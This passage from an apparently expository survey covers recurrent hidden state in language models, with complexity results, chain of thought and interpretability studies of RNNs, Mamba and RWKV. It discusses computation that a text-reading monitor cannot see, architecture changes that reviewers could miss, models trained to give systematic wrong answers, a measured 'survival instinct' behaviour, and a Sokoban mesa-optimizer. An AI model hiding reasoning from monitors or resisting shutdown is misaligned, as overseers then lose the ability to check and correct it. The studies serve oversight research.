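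The claim also concerns one fixed model and games of unlimited length. Any two series of swaps combine into a single rearrangement, so a circuit can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, as it does for parity, using a table of $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ entries. A game of 1,000 swaps takes ten rounds of merging. A transformer could therefore track games of any length if its number of layers grew slowly, with $\log n$. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

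### Why Mamba's state adds so little

Unrolling the update rule of a linear recurrent layer, starting from an empty state, gives

$S_t = \sum_{j \le t} (A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1})\, B_j x_j$

Threshold circuits can do the sum at fixed depth, so the layer's power depends on how hard the products of the factors $A$ are to compute. In S4, a predecessor of Mamba, the factor is the same at every step, so each product is a power of one matrix. Mamba's factors vary with the input but are diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own decay factor and the products can be computed by multiplying ordinary numbers separately for each entry. Fixed-depth circuits can do both calculations, so S4 and Mamba are in TC⁰ along with the transformer. In *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) reach the same result for Mamba when it computes with much higher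 numerical precision.

A diagonal factor can't perform a swap, because it can only scale each entry in place, and a swap has to move the content of one slot into another. The nonlinear functions that Mamba applies between its layers don't help, because they are outside the recurrence.

Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on sequences of rearrangements. They used only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which are hard for the same reason as the full 120. For each sequence length, they looked for the fewest layers a model needed to reach 90% accuracy. A nonlinear recurrent network needed one layer at every length, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

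This fits the theory, but the same thing happened on a second set of 60 operations for which a fixed-depth circuit exists. The conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ therefore can't explain the whole gap. Either these models can solve only part of TC⁰, or training fails to find the fixed-depth solution. S4 and Mamba often needed fewer layers than the transformer, so their state was of some use in practice.

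### How richer updates escape the limit

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that no linear recurrent model of fixed precision can compute parity at every length unless some factor multiplying its state has a negative or complex eigenvalue (the amount by which a matrix stretches a particular direction). A linear layer can compute parity by multiplying its state by −1 each time it reads a 1. If the factor is zero or positive, a one-number state reading an endless string of 1s either approaches a limit or keeps moving in one direction, and at fixed precision each step eventually becomes indistinguishable from the next. In the paper's experiment, models with diagonal factors were trained on strings of up to 40 bits and tested on strings of up to 256. Extending the factors' permitted range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] raised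 accuracy from random guessing to perfect.

Negative diagonal factors still can't swap two slots. DeltaNet can, through its update, the delta rule. The layer looks up what the state currently returns for the key $k_t$, compares it with the new value $v_t$, and corrects a fraction $\beta_t$ of the difference:

$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t (v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)k_t^\top = S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$

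If $k_t$ has length 1, the factor in brackets multiplies the state's component along $k_t$ by the eigenvalue $1 - \beta_t$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The original DeltaNet keeps $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1, so this eigenvalue is never negative. Doubling the range of $\beta_t$ lets the eigenvalue go down to −1.

Suppose two slots hold $(a, b)$, the key is $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and there is no new value to write. At $\beta = 1$, the update leaves $(a+b)/2$ in both slots, so the state no longer records which slot held which value. At $\beta = 2$, it swaps the contents exactly, giving $(b, a)$. In the shell game, the key has $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ at the two slots to be exchanged and zeros elsewhere, so a single layer can track the balls with one update per swap.

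Developers don't always use the wider range. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for a 7-billion-parameter model in which three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet and the fourth is attention. The paper reports that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, which also use delta-rule layers, don't use it. The result of Grazzi and colleagues implies that the recurrent layers of those three models can't, on their own, track even two balls through an unlimited number of swaps. So knowing that a model has delta-rule layers isn't enough for an overseer to tell what its hidden state can do.

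Nonlinear recurrence avoids the limit more simply, because the function $f$ in the general rule $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ can be the table of 1,200 entries. A nonlinear recurrent network can also solve problems that no linear recurrent layer is likely to solve, such as following a path through a list of arrows. Suppose the path starts at 1 and the arrows are 1→4, 2→3, 4→6 and 5→6. The network stores its current position and changes it only when the next arrow it reads starts there, so its state goes 4, 4, 6, 6. Unlike in the shell game, the number of possible states grows with the length of the list.

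### What parallel training costs

The price of a more powerful update is that a computer may have to wait longer for each result. In Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, the price is the circuit depth needed to process a text of $n$ tokens:

| Update rule | A hard problem it can solve | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | None outside TC⁰ | $\log n$ |
| DeltaNet (wider range), RWKV-7 | Multiplying a long series of 3×3 matrices | $\log n \log^* n$ |
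| Nonlinear, about $\log n$ bits per number | Following a path through a list of arrows | Probably $\log^2 n$ |
| Nonlinear, polynomially many bits | Simulating a general-purpose computer | Probably more than any power of $\log n$ |

$\log^* n$ grows so slowly that the richer linear layers need only about three times the depth of a transformer for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. At those lengths, $\log_2 n$ is 16 to 20 and its square is 256 to 400, so nonlinear recurrence adds a further factor of 16 to 20 even with ideal parallel hardware.

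Real hardware is unlikely to get that close. The circuit reaches a depth of $\log^2 n$ by merging tables that have a row for every possible state. These tables are far too large to build for a working model, so developers normally run nonlinear recurrence one step at a time. The resulting slow training, more than any concern about oversight, has kept the most powerful kind of hidden state out of most large language models.

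The ranking mostly held in experiments. Merrill and colleagues trained models to follow arrows in graphs of up to 100 nodes, and all did well at those sizes. On graphs of up to 300 nodes, only the nonlinear network stayed near perfect. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear network learned to multiply sequences of 3×3 matrices modulo a fixed number, while the transformer and Mamba did poorly even at the lengths they had trained on.

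### Written text as a substitute for state

A transformer can also play the shell game by writing down the order of the balls after each swap. Each forward pass then needs only the last order and the next swap, so a fixed number of layers is enough. If the model has a separate token for each of the 120 orders, a game of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 extra tokens. Spelling out each order, as in "C B E D A", takes about five times as many tokens, but a person can read it without a key.

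Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can solve, for an input of $n$ tokens:

- **About $\log n$ steps** add little. They prove that the model can solve at most those problems that need only logarithmic memory. A tighter result, listed in the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), keeps ordinary softmax attention within TC⁰.
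- **About $n$ steps** are enough for the shell game and for any other problem with a fixed, finite number of states.
- **Polynomially many steps** let the model solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step, including the symbol written and the direction moved. The transformer reads a tape cell by using attention to find the last token that recorded a write to it. The serial steps are therefore carried out in the text, with the KV cache as memory. The construction needs idealized attention and a slightly modified normalization step, and Merrill and Sabharwal accept that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Mozer and colleagues also cite *Chain of Thought Empowers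 Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma, 2024) for the point that written reasoning adds computational power.

Any 120 distinct symbols would serve for the shell game, so the proof leaves open whether a person could read the text.

However, extra tokens give a transformer more serial computation only if they carry intermediate results. Blank tokens appended to the input add only parallel computation, and even with polynomially many of them, a transformer solves exactly the problems in TC⁰. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid model with enough blank tokens can solve every problem in NC¹, including evaluating nested formulas of ANDs and ORs. A hybrid can therefore use blank tokens to do some computations that a transformer can do only by writing out intermediate results, and a monitor that reads the text would not see those computations.

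### What a fixed-size state cannot hold

The opposite limit needs no unproved conjecture. Suppose a model reads a string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$ and must then repeat it from its hidden state alone. There are $D^L$ possible strings. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, and from each value the model produces one particular output, assuming it always picks its most probable token. It can therefore copy at most $2^b$ strings correctly. If all strings are equally likely,

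$P(\text{correct copy}) \le 2^b / D^L$

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model with a fixed-size state can copy only as many different strings as its state can distinguish, whatever its update rule or parameter count. To copy every string of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the state needs $1{,}000 \times \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15{,}600$ bits. A state ten bits smaller can copy at most one in 1,024 of those strings. A two-layer transformer avoids this limit because its cache grows with the text. It copies by finding where the last few tokens occurred earlier and outputting the token that followed them.

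In practice the bound is loose. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives the state size of a linear attention head with vectors of $d$ numbers as $d^2 + d$ numbers, or 16,512 for $d = 128$. One Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid holds about 550,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8.8 million bits, which is enough bits to store more than 560,000 arbitrary tokens. Writing out everything that layer could hold as text would therefore take over half a million tokens, though a trained model may use only a small part of that capacity.

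Recurrent models can fail to copy strings that are well within the capacity of their state. Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of random letters. A 300-letter string contains about 1,400 bits, which would fit into 45 32-bit numbers, yet the best fixed-state model needed a hundred times as many examples as the transformers to learn the task. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. Recurrent models seem to have difficulty learning to store and retrieve exact details, and a bigger state doesn't necessarily solve this.

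Hybrid models can leave retrieval to attention. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this. The researchers had hybrids read a text, saved the KV cache and the recurrent state, and then let the models answer a question with only one of the two. They conclude that the recurrent state does not work as a memory the model can look things up in. If so, an auditor looking for a particular quoted fact in a hybrid should start with the cache, which ordinary transformers also have.

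Some problems need both recurrence and attention. Suppose a program has a long list of bits and five variables that hold positions in the list. It swaps the variables' values many times, then asks for the bit at the position held in the first variable. The recurrent layers can follow the swaps, and attention can look up the bit. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid that switches layer type only once can solve this at every length, whichever type comes first. A pure transformer fails to follow the swaps, assuming the usual complexity conjecture, and a purely recurrent model fails to retain the list. In tests with small trained models, only the hybrid remained accurate as the list and the number of swaps grew.

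### Whether transformers need recurrence

Because of these limits, Mozer and colleagues argue that developers should move much of a model's thinking from text into recurrent activations. They accept writing for working through a calculus problem, but call it a "cop out" for inferences that people make without noticing, and compare it to continually reminding yourself how two characters in a novel are related. They also find looping inadequate because it only gives the state more layers to move up through. (Sharing the cache between loops, as MBaert describes, would remove that obstacle.) In their view, tracking an arbitrary state indefinitely requires steps that a computer cannot run in parallel during training.

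Mozer and colleagues concede that transformers can look back at earlier tokens and can track two people's locations separately, without one combined state. They also regard DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues as promising, since it trains in parallel and still tracks more than a transformer can. Their general claim still holds for such layers, but the failures begin with harder problems, such as following arrows through an ever-larger graph.

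In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues draw a more conservative conclusion from the same theory, that designs should be as powerful as possible without giving up parallel training. This rules out most nonlinear recurrence. Such designs would affect oversight much less than the change Mozer and colleagues propose, because the unread depth would still grow only slightly faster than $\log n$.

Results on chain of thought also weaken the claim that hidden recurrence is necessary. A recurrent network whose numbers have polynomially many bits can solve only problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A transformer that writes polynomially many steps can solve all of those problems. In this idealized setting, hidden state adds no ability that text lacks, so the argument for it must rest on how many tokens it saves. The saving could be very large, because doubling the number of tokens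 and squaring it both keep the number polynomial.

Training cost may not always keep developers from using recurrence. Mozer and colleagues suggest pretraining a model in parallel as an ordinary transformer and adding the recurrent connections later. The model could then lose its readable bottleneck late in development, and reviewers who checked the architecture only at the start of training would miss the change.

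## Experiments on reading small recurrent networks

Depth and complexity classes limit what a hidden state can do, but they don't show what a trained network does with it. Some people expect this to be easier to find out in recurrent networks than in transformers. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a repeated operation appears in its weights once, as a loop. A transformer that doesn't write out its reasoning has to repeat the operation in several layers, each with its own weights, and an analyst has to recognize every copy.

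The forum post *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability* notes that a recurrent network has a well-defined state between tokens, so an observer can feed in one token and see how the state changes. It proposes rounding every weight to −1, 0 or 1 and every activation to a single bit. The network would then be a finite-state machine made of logic gates, which existing software could simplify. One commenter agreed that recurrent networks might be easier to interpret, but expected the rounded network to need many more neurons and to be no more readable. The post reports no experiments, so better evidence comes from small recurrent networks that researchers have reverse-engineered.

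### Fixed points and the line attractor

A network's hidden state moves through a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. Fixed-point analysis, which David Sussillo and Omri Barak published in 2013, looks for the places where this movement stops. In the parity network, an incoming 0 leaves the hidden bit unchanged, so 0 and 1 are both fixed points for that input. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, apply the method to networks with the general update rule $f$ and $N$ hidden numbers:

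1. Keep the weights as they are, set the input to zero, and search for states that minimize $q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - f(h, 0)\rVert^2$. A state with $q$ close to zero barely changes. The search starts from many states that the network visits on real inputs, so that it finds fixed points relevant to the task.
2. Near a fixed point $h^*$, replace $f$ with a linear approximation. If $\Delta h_t$ is the distance from $h^*$, then $\Delta h_t \approx J_{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{inp}\,x_t$. The two matrices record how much each number in the new state responds to a small change in the old state or the input.
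3. Compute the eigenvalues of $J_{rec}$. After $k$ steps, a push along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has been multiplied by $\lambda^k$. Its time constant is $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ tokens, which is about 9 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 1,000 for $\lambda = 0.999$.
4. Check which inputs push the state along the directions that last.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network to classify text as positive or negative. The three datasets were 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Plots of single hidden units looked inscrutable. But in the paper's main example, an LSTM (a common recurrent network with gates) trained on Yelp, two or three dimensions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state.

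This network's roughly 500 fixed points lay along a curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The state stayed close to where the last push had left it on the curve, decaying with a time constant of around 1,000 tokens, while the average review was about 175 words long. Such a curve is called a line attractor because nearby states move onto it but do not drift along it. The network was in effect keeping a running count of positive and negative words. Nearly all the other combinations of network and dataset had the same mechanism, though one simple recurrent network also showed an unstable oscillation.

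The method clearly succeeded here, but the task was easy. A classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, and on IMDB it beat all four recurrent networks. Counting words therefore explains most of the accuracy but not the LSTM's small advantage, which may come from phrases such as "not bad". The linear approximation was off by about 10% at each step. These errors built up over a review, so the approximated network classified much less accurately than the original.

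*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examines a network trained on an artificial task in which "extremely" affects only the next word and "not" affects the next four. The network had a line attractor plus other directions along which activity faded quickly, some associated with "extremely" and others with "not". *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to networks that sort requests by what the user wants. With $N$ categories, the attractor generally has $N - 1$ dimensions, so two categories give a line and three give a triangle.

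### Extracting a finite automaton

A more ambitious aim is to replace the whole network with a readable machine, such as a finite automaton. A finite automaton is a list of states with a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. Parity needs two states, and the shell game with five balls needs 120.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown automaton from the answers to two kinds of query, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. The first is whether the automaton accepts a particular string, which they answered by running the trained network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the answer must include a string that it gets wrong.

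Nobody can answer the second question exactly for a network, so Weiss and colleagues approximated it by dividing the space of hidden states into regions. Their program begins with a single region. If two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton, the program runs the network on continuations of both strings. If the results contradict the automaton, L* receives a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the program splits it. Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement with the network, but running out of counterexamples doesn't prove that the automaton is right.

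The method worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on seven standard test languages, each needing at most five states, and recovered the correct automaton for each in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and recovered the original exactly in 36 cases. A 1996 approach that splits each hidden dimension in two would have created $2^{50}$ regions for the smallest of these networks, and did not finish in 1,000 seconds.

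Extraction can fail when a network has learned a more complicated rule than its designers intended. One LSTM classified simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The extraction program soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After nearly three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training examples was close to random, and the extraction then timed out. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe this network. The failed extraction still exposed errors that the test set had missed, which is useful to an overseer.

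Some tasks, such as recognizing strings of balanced parentheses, cannot be solved by any finite automaton. On this task, each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to a certain depth of nesting, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The final automata reached a depth of eight. A person could guess the general rule from this series, but the extraction could never have produced it.

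### A network that plans in its hidden state

Classifying text and recognizing strings require little foresight, but the safety concern about hidden state is mainly that it could conceal planning. The most thorough study of a planning network concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

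The network's architecture comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). It has three recurrent layers that run three times for every move, and the last layer's output feeds into the first layer on the next run. The state also persists from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the 10×10 grid, so the main hidden state has 9,600 numbers. A version with 1.29 million parameters learned from rewards alone, without being given the rules or any method of planning. It received points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing, and lost 0.1 for every step.

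Two groups first looked for plans with linear probes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested their probes by changing the hidden state on 200 handmade levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used much harder levels. Their best probe used the hidden state at one square to predict the direction in which a box would next leave it. It predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

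To check that the network used this information, Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change to the hidden state that would raise the probe's score for a different direction. The box then moved in the chosen direction in 49% of cases. Many failures involved pushes that would have jammed the box. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked, the rate was 82.5%.

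The plan also explained why the network often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. The probes showed that the plan was worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster during them. When the researchers showed the network the same opening position for six extra steps before letting it move, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network was walking in circles to get more time to compute. An observer watching only the moves would have seen the delay but not the improvement in the plan.

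A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the plan can be read directly from the network's channels, without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that store parts of a route. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "box down" channel is active at the first two squares and a "box right" channel at the next two. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others the following forty. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over.

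The routes grow by a simple procedure, which the researchers read from the weights:

- Weights that respond to the picture of the level activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
- Other weights extend each route by one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Weaker weights add turns, so a route normally runs straight until something blocks it.
- Walls produce negative values. The same extension weights carry these back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
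- If two short-term routes compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

Experiments support each part of this account. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't explain the result. Forcing the negative values at obstacles to be positive made the planned route go straight through a wall in one level. Across 512 levels, this change prevented a route from being erased in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. Removing the weights between the "down" and "right" channels left two competing routes active at the same time.

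Direct edits to the channels also changed the player's next move more reliably than edits through the earlier probes:

| What the researchers edited | Edits that changed the move as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass on the next action | 98.9–99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe from 2024 | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe from 2024 | 20.7% |

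The agent-movement channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude the other cases. They attribute the probes' lower scores to channels that merely correlate with the plan. More importantly, the probes had not revealed that the network holds several plans at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of either in 2024 and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search explicitly, but the later study of the same network found both. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well and still leave out much of the procedure that produces it.

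Knowing the procedure also revealed how the network selects a route. It takes the route that connects first, which is usually the shortest because routes grow one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a starting state in which a route of 13 squares and one of 7 each had two squares left to complete, and it took the longer one, even though the shorter one earns more training reward. They regard the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal planning, and this mismatch as a harmless case of a goal that differs from the reward. In ordinary levels, both goals usually lead to the same route, so watching the moves would rarely have revealed the difference.

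The same knowledge helped on larger levels, where routes faded before they connected. Strengthening the recurrent weights by 20% raised the largest solvable zig-zag level from 15×15 to 25×25. Strengthening them further could make the plan chaotic.

The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. Four more networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels and extension weights, but the detailed account covers only one of the five.

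Recurrence helped this analysis because one set of extension weights accounts for every square added to a route. The grid probably helped at least as much, because every hidden number belongs to a square on the board and a person can look at a channel and see a path. The hidden state of a language model has no such map. The 2024 study also found a plan that affected behaviour in a feedforward network trained on the same game. Guez and colleagues had found that such networks play worse than the best recurrent ones, but nobody in these studies reverse-engineered one to see whether its procedure was harder to follow.

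### Onion representations

Linear probes are based on the assumption that a network stores each piece of information along its own direction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks that don't store information this way. They trained GRUs, another common type of gated recurrent network, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of all sizes learned the task, repeating at least 95% of sequences without error.

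The smallest networks stored each symbol's position by magnitude. Even a single number can store the digits 3, 7 and 2 in order this way, as 3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72. The first digit dominates, and subtracting it leaves 0.72, in which the 7 dominates. A linear probe can only multiply the number by a weight and add a constant, which can't return the second digit of every such number. In the GRUs, each symbol has its own direction, and a gradually closing gate adds each later symbol at a smaller scale. When the network outputs the first symbol, it receives that symbol back as its next input and removes it from the state, which exposes the second. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

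They tested three accounts of the storage by using each to change chosen symbols in the hidden state, then checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence correctly:

| Assumed storage | 48 hidden numbers | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
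| Onion layers | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the onion account fits the two smallest networks. Standard probes failed there too, including a nonlinear one, because they tried to read every position at once, while probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. An auditor using only the standard probes might have concluded that the state did not contain the sequence, although the network could repeat it almost perfectly.

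The larger networks had room for separate directions and used them. Onion edits also work on these networks, so a successful edit does not by itself show how a network normally stores information. Onion storage seems to arise partly from lack of space, since the small networks have only 64 numbers to distinguish 270 combinations of symbol and position. Feedback also matters, because networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as input stored the positions linearly.

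Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that onion storage suits only information a network needs in a fixed order, and that it may not occur in models used in practice. They point out that large language models pack a huge number of features into comparatively small vectors, so these models may face similar pressure. The researchers did not test transformers or state-space models.

### From small networks to large language models

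These experiments show that a recurrent hidden state can in principle be read. They are much weaker evidence that recurrent networks are easier to read than feedforward ones. Taufeeque and colleagues list several small transformers that researchers have explained very thoroughly, including one that finds paths in small binary trees, so small size and a simple task may matter more for readability than the architecture.

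The researchers also knew what to look for, because a Sokoban player needs routes and a network that repeats a sequence must store its symbols in order. Csordás and colleagues still had to reject two reasonable guesses before they found the right one. An overseer looking for an unknown plan in a language model would not know which variables to look for. Inspection by hand also becomes impractical, since one recurrent layer of the language model Olmo Hybrid holds over fifty times as many numbers as the Sokoban network's main state.

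The recurrence in current language models also differs from that in these small networks, which all update their state nonlinearly. In a linear recurrent layer, the second step of fixed-point analysis needs no approximation, because the factor $A_t$ gives the exact effect of the old state on the new one. But $A_t$ can change with every token, and there are still nonlinear operations between layers. Mamba and RWKV language models, on which researchers have tried probing and steering, are therefore a more direct test than the small networks.

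## The same interpretability tools on transformers and recurrent language models

When Mamba appeared in 2023, researchers already had tools for interpreting transformers but didn't know whether those tools would work on a recurrent language model. Several groups tried them in 2024. Their experiments are the most direct test of whether recurrence across tokens makes a model harder to interpret, because they use the same method on both architectures, in several cases at matched sizes.

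Many of these tools work on the residual stream, which both architectures have. The stream holds a vector for each token, and each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Mamba's recurrent state is separate from the stream, so a tool can work well on the stream without revealing anything about that state.

### Steering, lenses and probes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability tools on two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV. Their closest comparison matched a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters against BTLM, a transformer with about 3 billion. Both had learned from the same text, and the researchers gave both the same chat training. They also compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with Llama 2 Chat, but that comparison is weaker because Meta had given Llama different chat training.

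The first tool, activation steering, changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. To find the vector, the researchers used two-way multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. They ran each question once with the answer that shows a given behaviour and once with the other answer. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the difference between the average activations:

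$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{no behaviour}]$

They multiplied it by numbers between −3 and 3 and tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a "survival instinct". Steering worked best in the middle layers of every model, but the effects were moderate. Even at the best layer for each multiplier, the largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for BTLM. Steering hardly changed sycophancy in either model. For some behaviours, RWKV responded less than Llama but more consistently. Llama's response sometimes reversed as the multiplier grew.

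The tuned lens corrects for differences in how layers encode information, which limit the logit lens. It learns a linear correction for each layer before converting the activation into token scores:

$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(M_\ell h + b_\ell)$

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV model, and compared the results with those for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. In all three architectures, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

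Mamba's lenses did worse than the other models' lenses at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the cause is Mamba's shared embedding table rather than recurrence. Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into token scores, so a lens on an early layer mostly returns the token the model has just read. A transformer with a shared table might well show the same pattern.

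The third experiment is the most relevant to oversight because it tests models that give wrong answers despite having the information to correct them. The researchers made eleven versions of Mamba and eleven of BTLM, each for a different yes-or-no task. They trained each version to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors if it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob. This is similar to overseeing a model whose answers people can check only on easy questions.

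A probe's score is how often it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Six kinds of probe scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on BTLM. The paper's main table lists 0.52 for one kind on BTLM, but the results for the separate tasks average 0.71. Mamba's small advantage is weak evidence that recurrence helps, because nearly half of it comes from one task, a set of science questions.

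The probes also failed on the same tasks in both models. They performed at chance on squaring numbers, although Mamba's own answers scored 0.77 when the prompt mentioned Alice, so the model had some relevant information that the probes did not detect. In a related test, a detector flagged new prompts whose probe outputs were unusual compared with those from easy Alice questions. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's slightly less well in Mamba (scores of 0.76 to 0.82) than in BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

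Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools largely work on recurrent models without modification, and the abstract of the published version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), repeats that conclusion. However, the steering vectors, lenses and probes described so far all act on the residual stream. The results show that a recurrent layer's output is about as readable as an attention layer's, but not whether the state that produced it can be read.

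### Steering the state

Paulo and colleagues ran one experiment on the recurrent state itself, called state steering. They computed the same average difference over recurrent states instead of residual-stream activations and added the result to the state. They had expected the compact state to make recurrent models easier to steer.

State steering changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV. Combining it with ordinary steering usually had a slightly larger effect than either method alone, but always less than the sum of their separate effects. For Mamba's survival instinct, the combination did slightly worse. The two methods probably overlap because a change to the residual stream also enters the state of the layers above, so ordinary steering already affects the state indirectly.

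Because the state persists, state steering needs only one addition, just before the response begins, while ordinary steering adds its vector at every token the model generates. With a vector for "use French" minus "write in English", a request for a story about dogs produced a story in French. A vector for hate minus love produced a story about sullen dogs with charred fur. These are selected examples, with no reported success rate.

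### Where a recurrent model keeps a fact

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked at how a model recalls facts, comparing Mamba-2.8b with a Pythia model of the same size. They used activation patching, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and save its activations. The answer is basketball.
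2. Run it on the same prompt with Pelé as the subject, so that the answer becomes soccer.
3. Repeat the second run, but restore one saved activation from the first, and measure how far the answer moves back towards basketball.

If $p$ is the probability of "basketball", the effect of the restored activation is

$\text{IE} = \dfrac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$

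An effect of 1 means that this one activation brings back the original answer completely, and 0 means that it makes no difference.

Across 400 facts, two places mattered in Mamba, as in earlier work on transformers. One was the last token of the subject, in the early and middle layers, where the model seems to retrieve stored information about the subject. The other was the last token of the prompt, in the late layers, where the answer emerges. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from processing text in order rather than from the architecture, because a model can't identify the subject until the end of its name.

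In Pythia, one type of component mattered at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. Mamba had no component that clearly specialized this way, so the researchers found it harder to tell which of its weights hold the facts.

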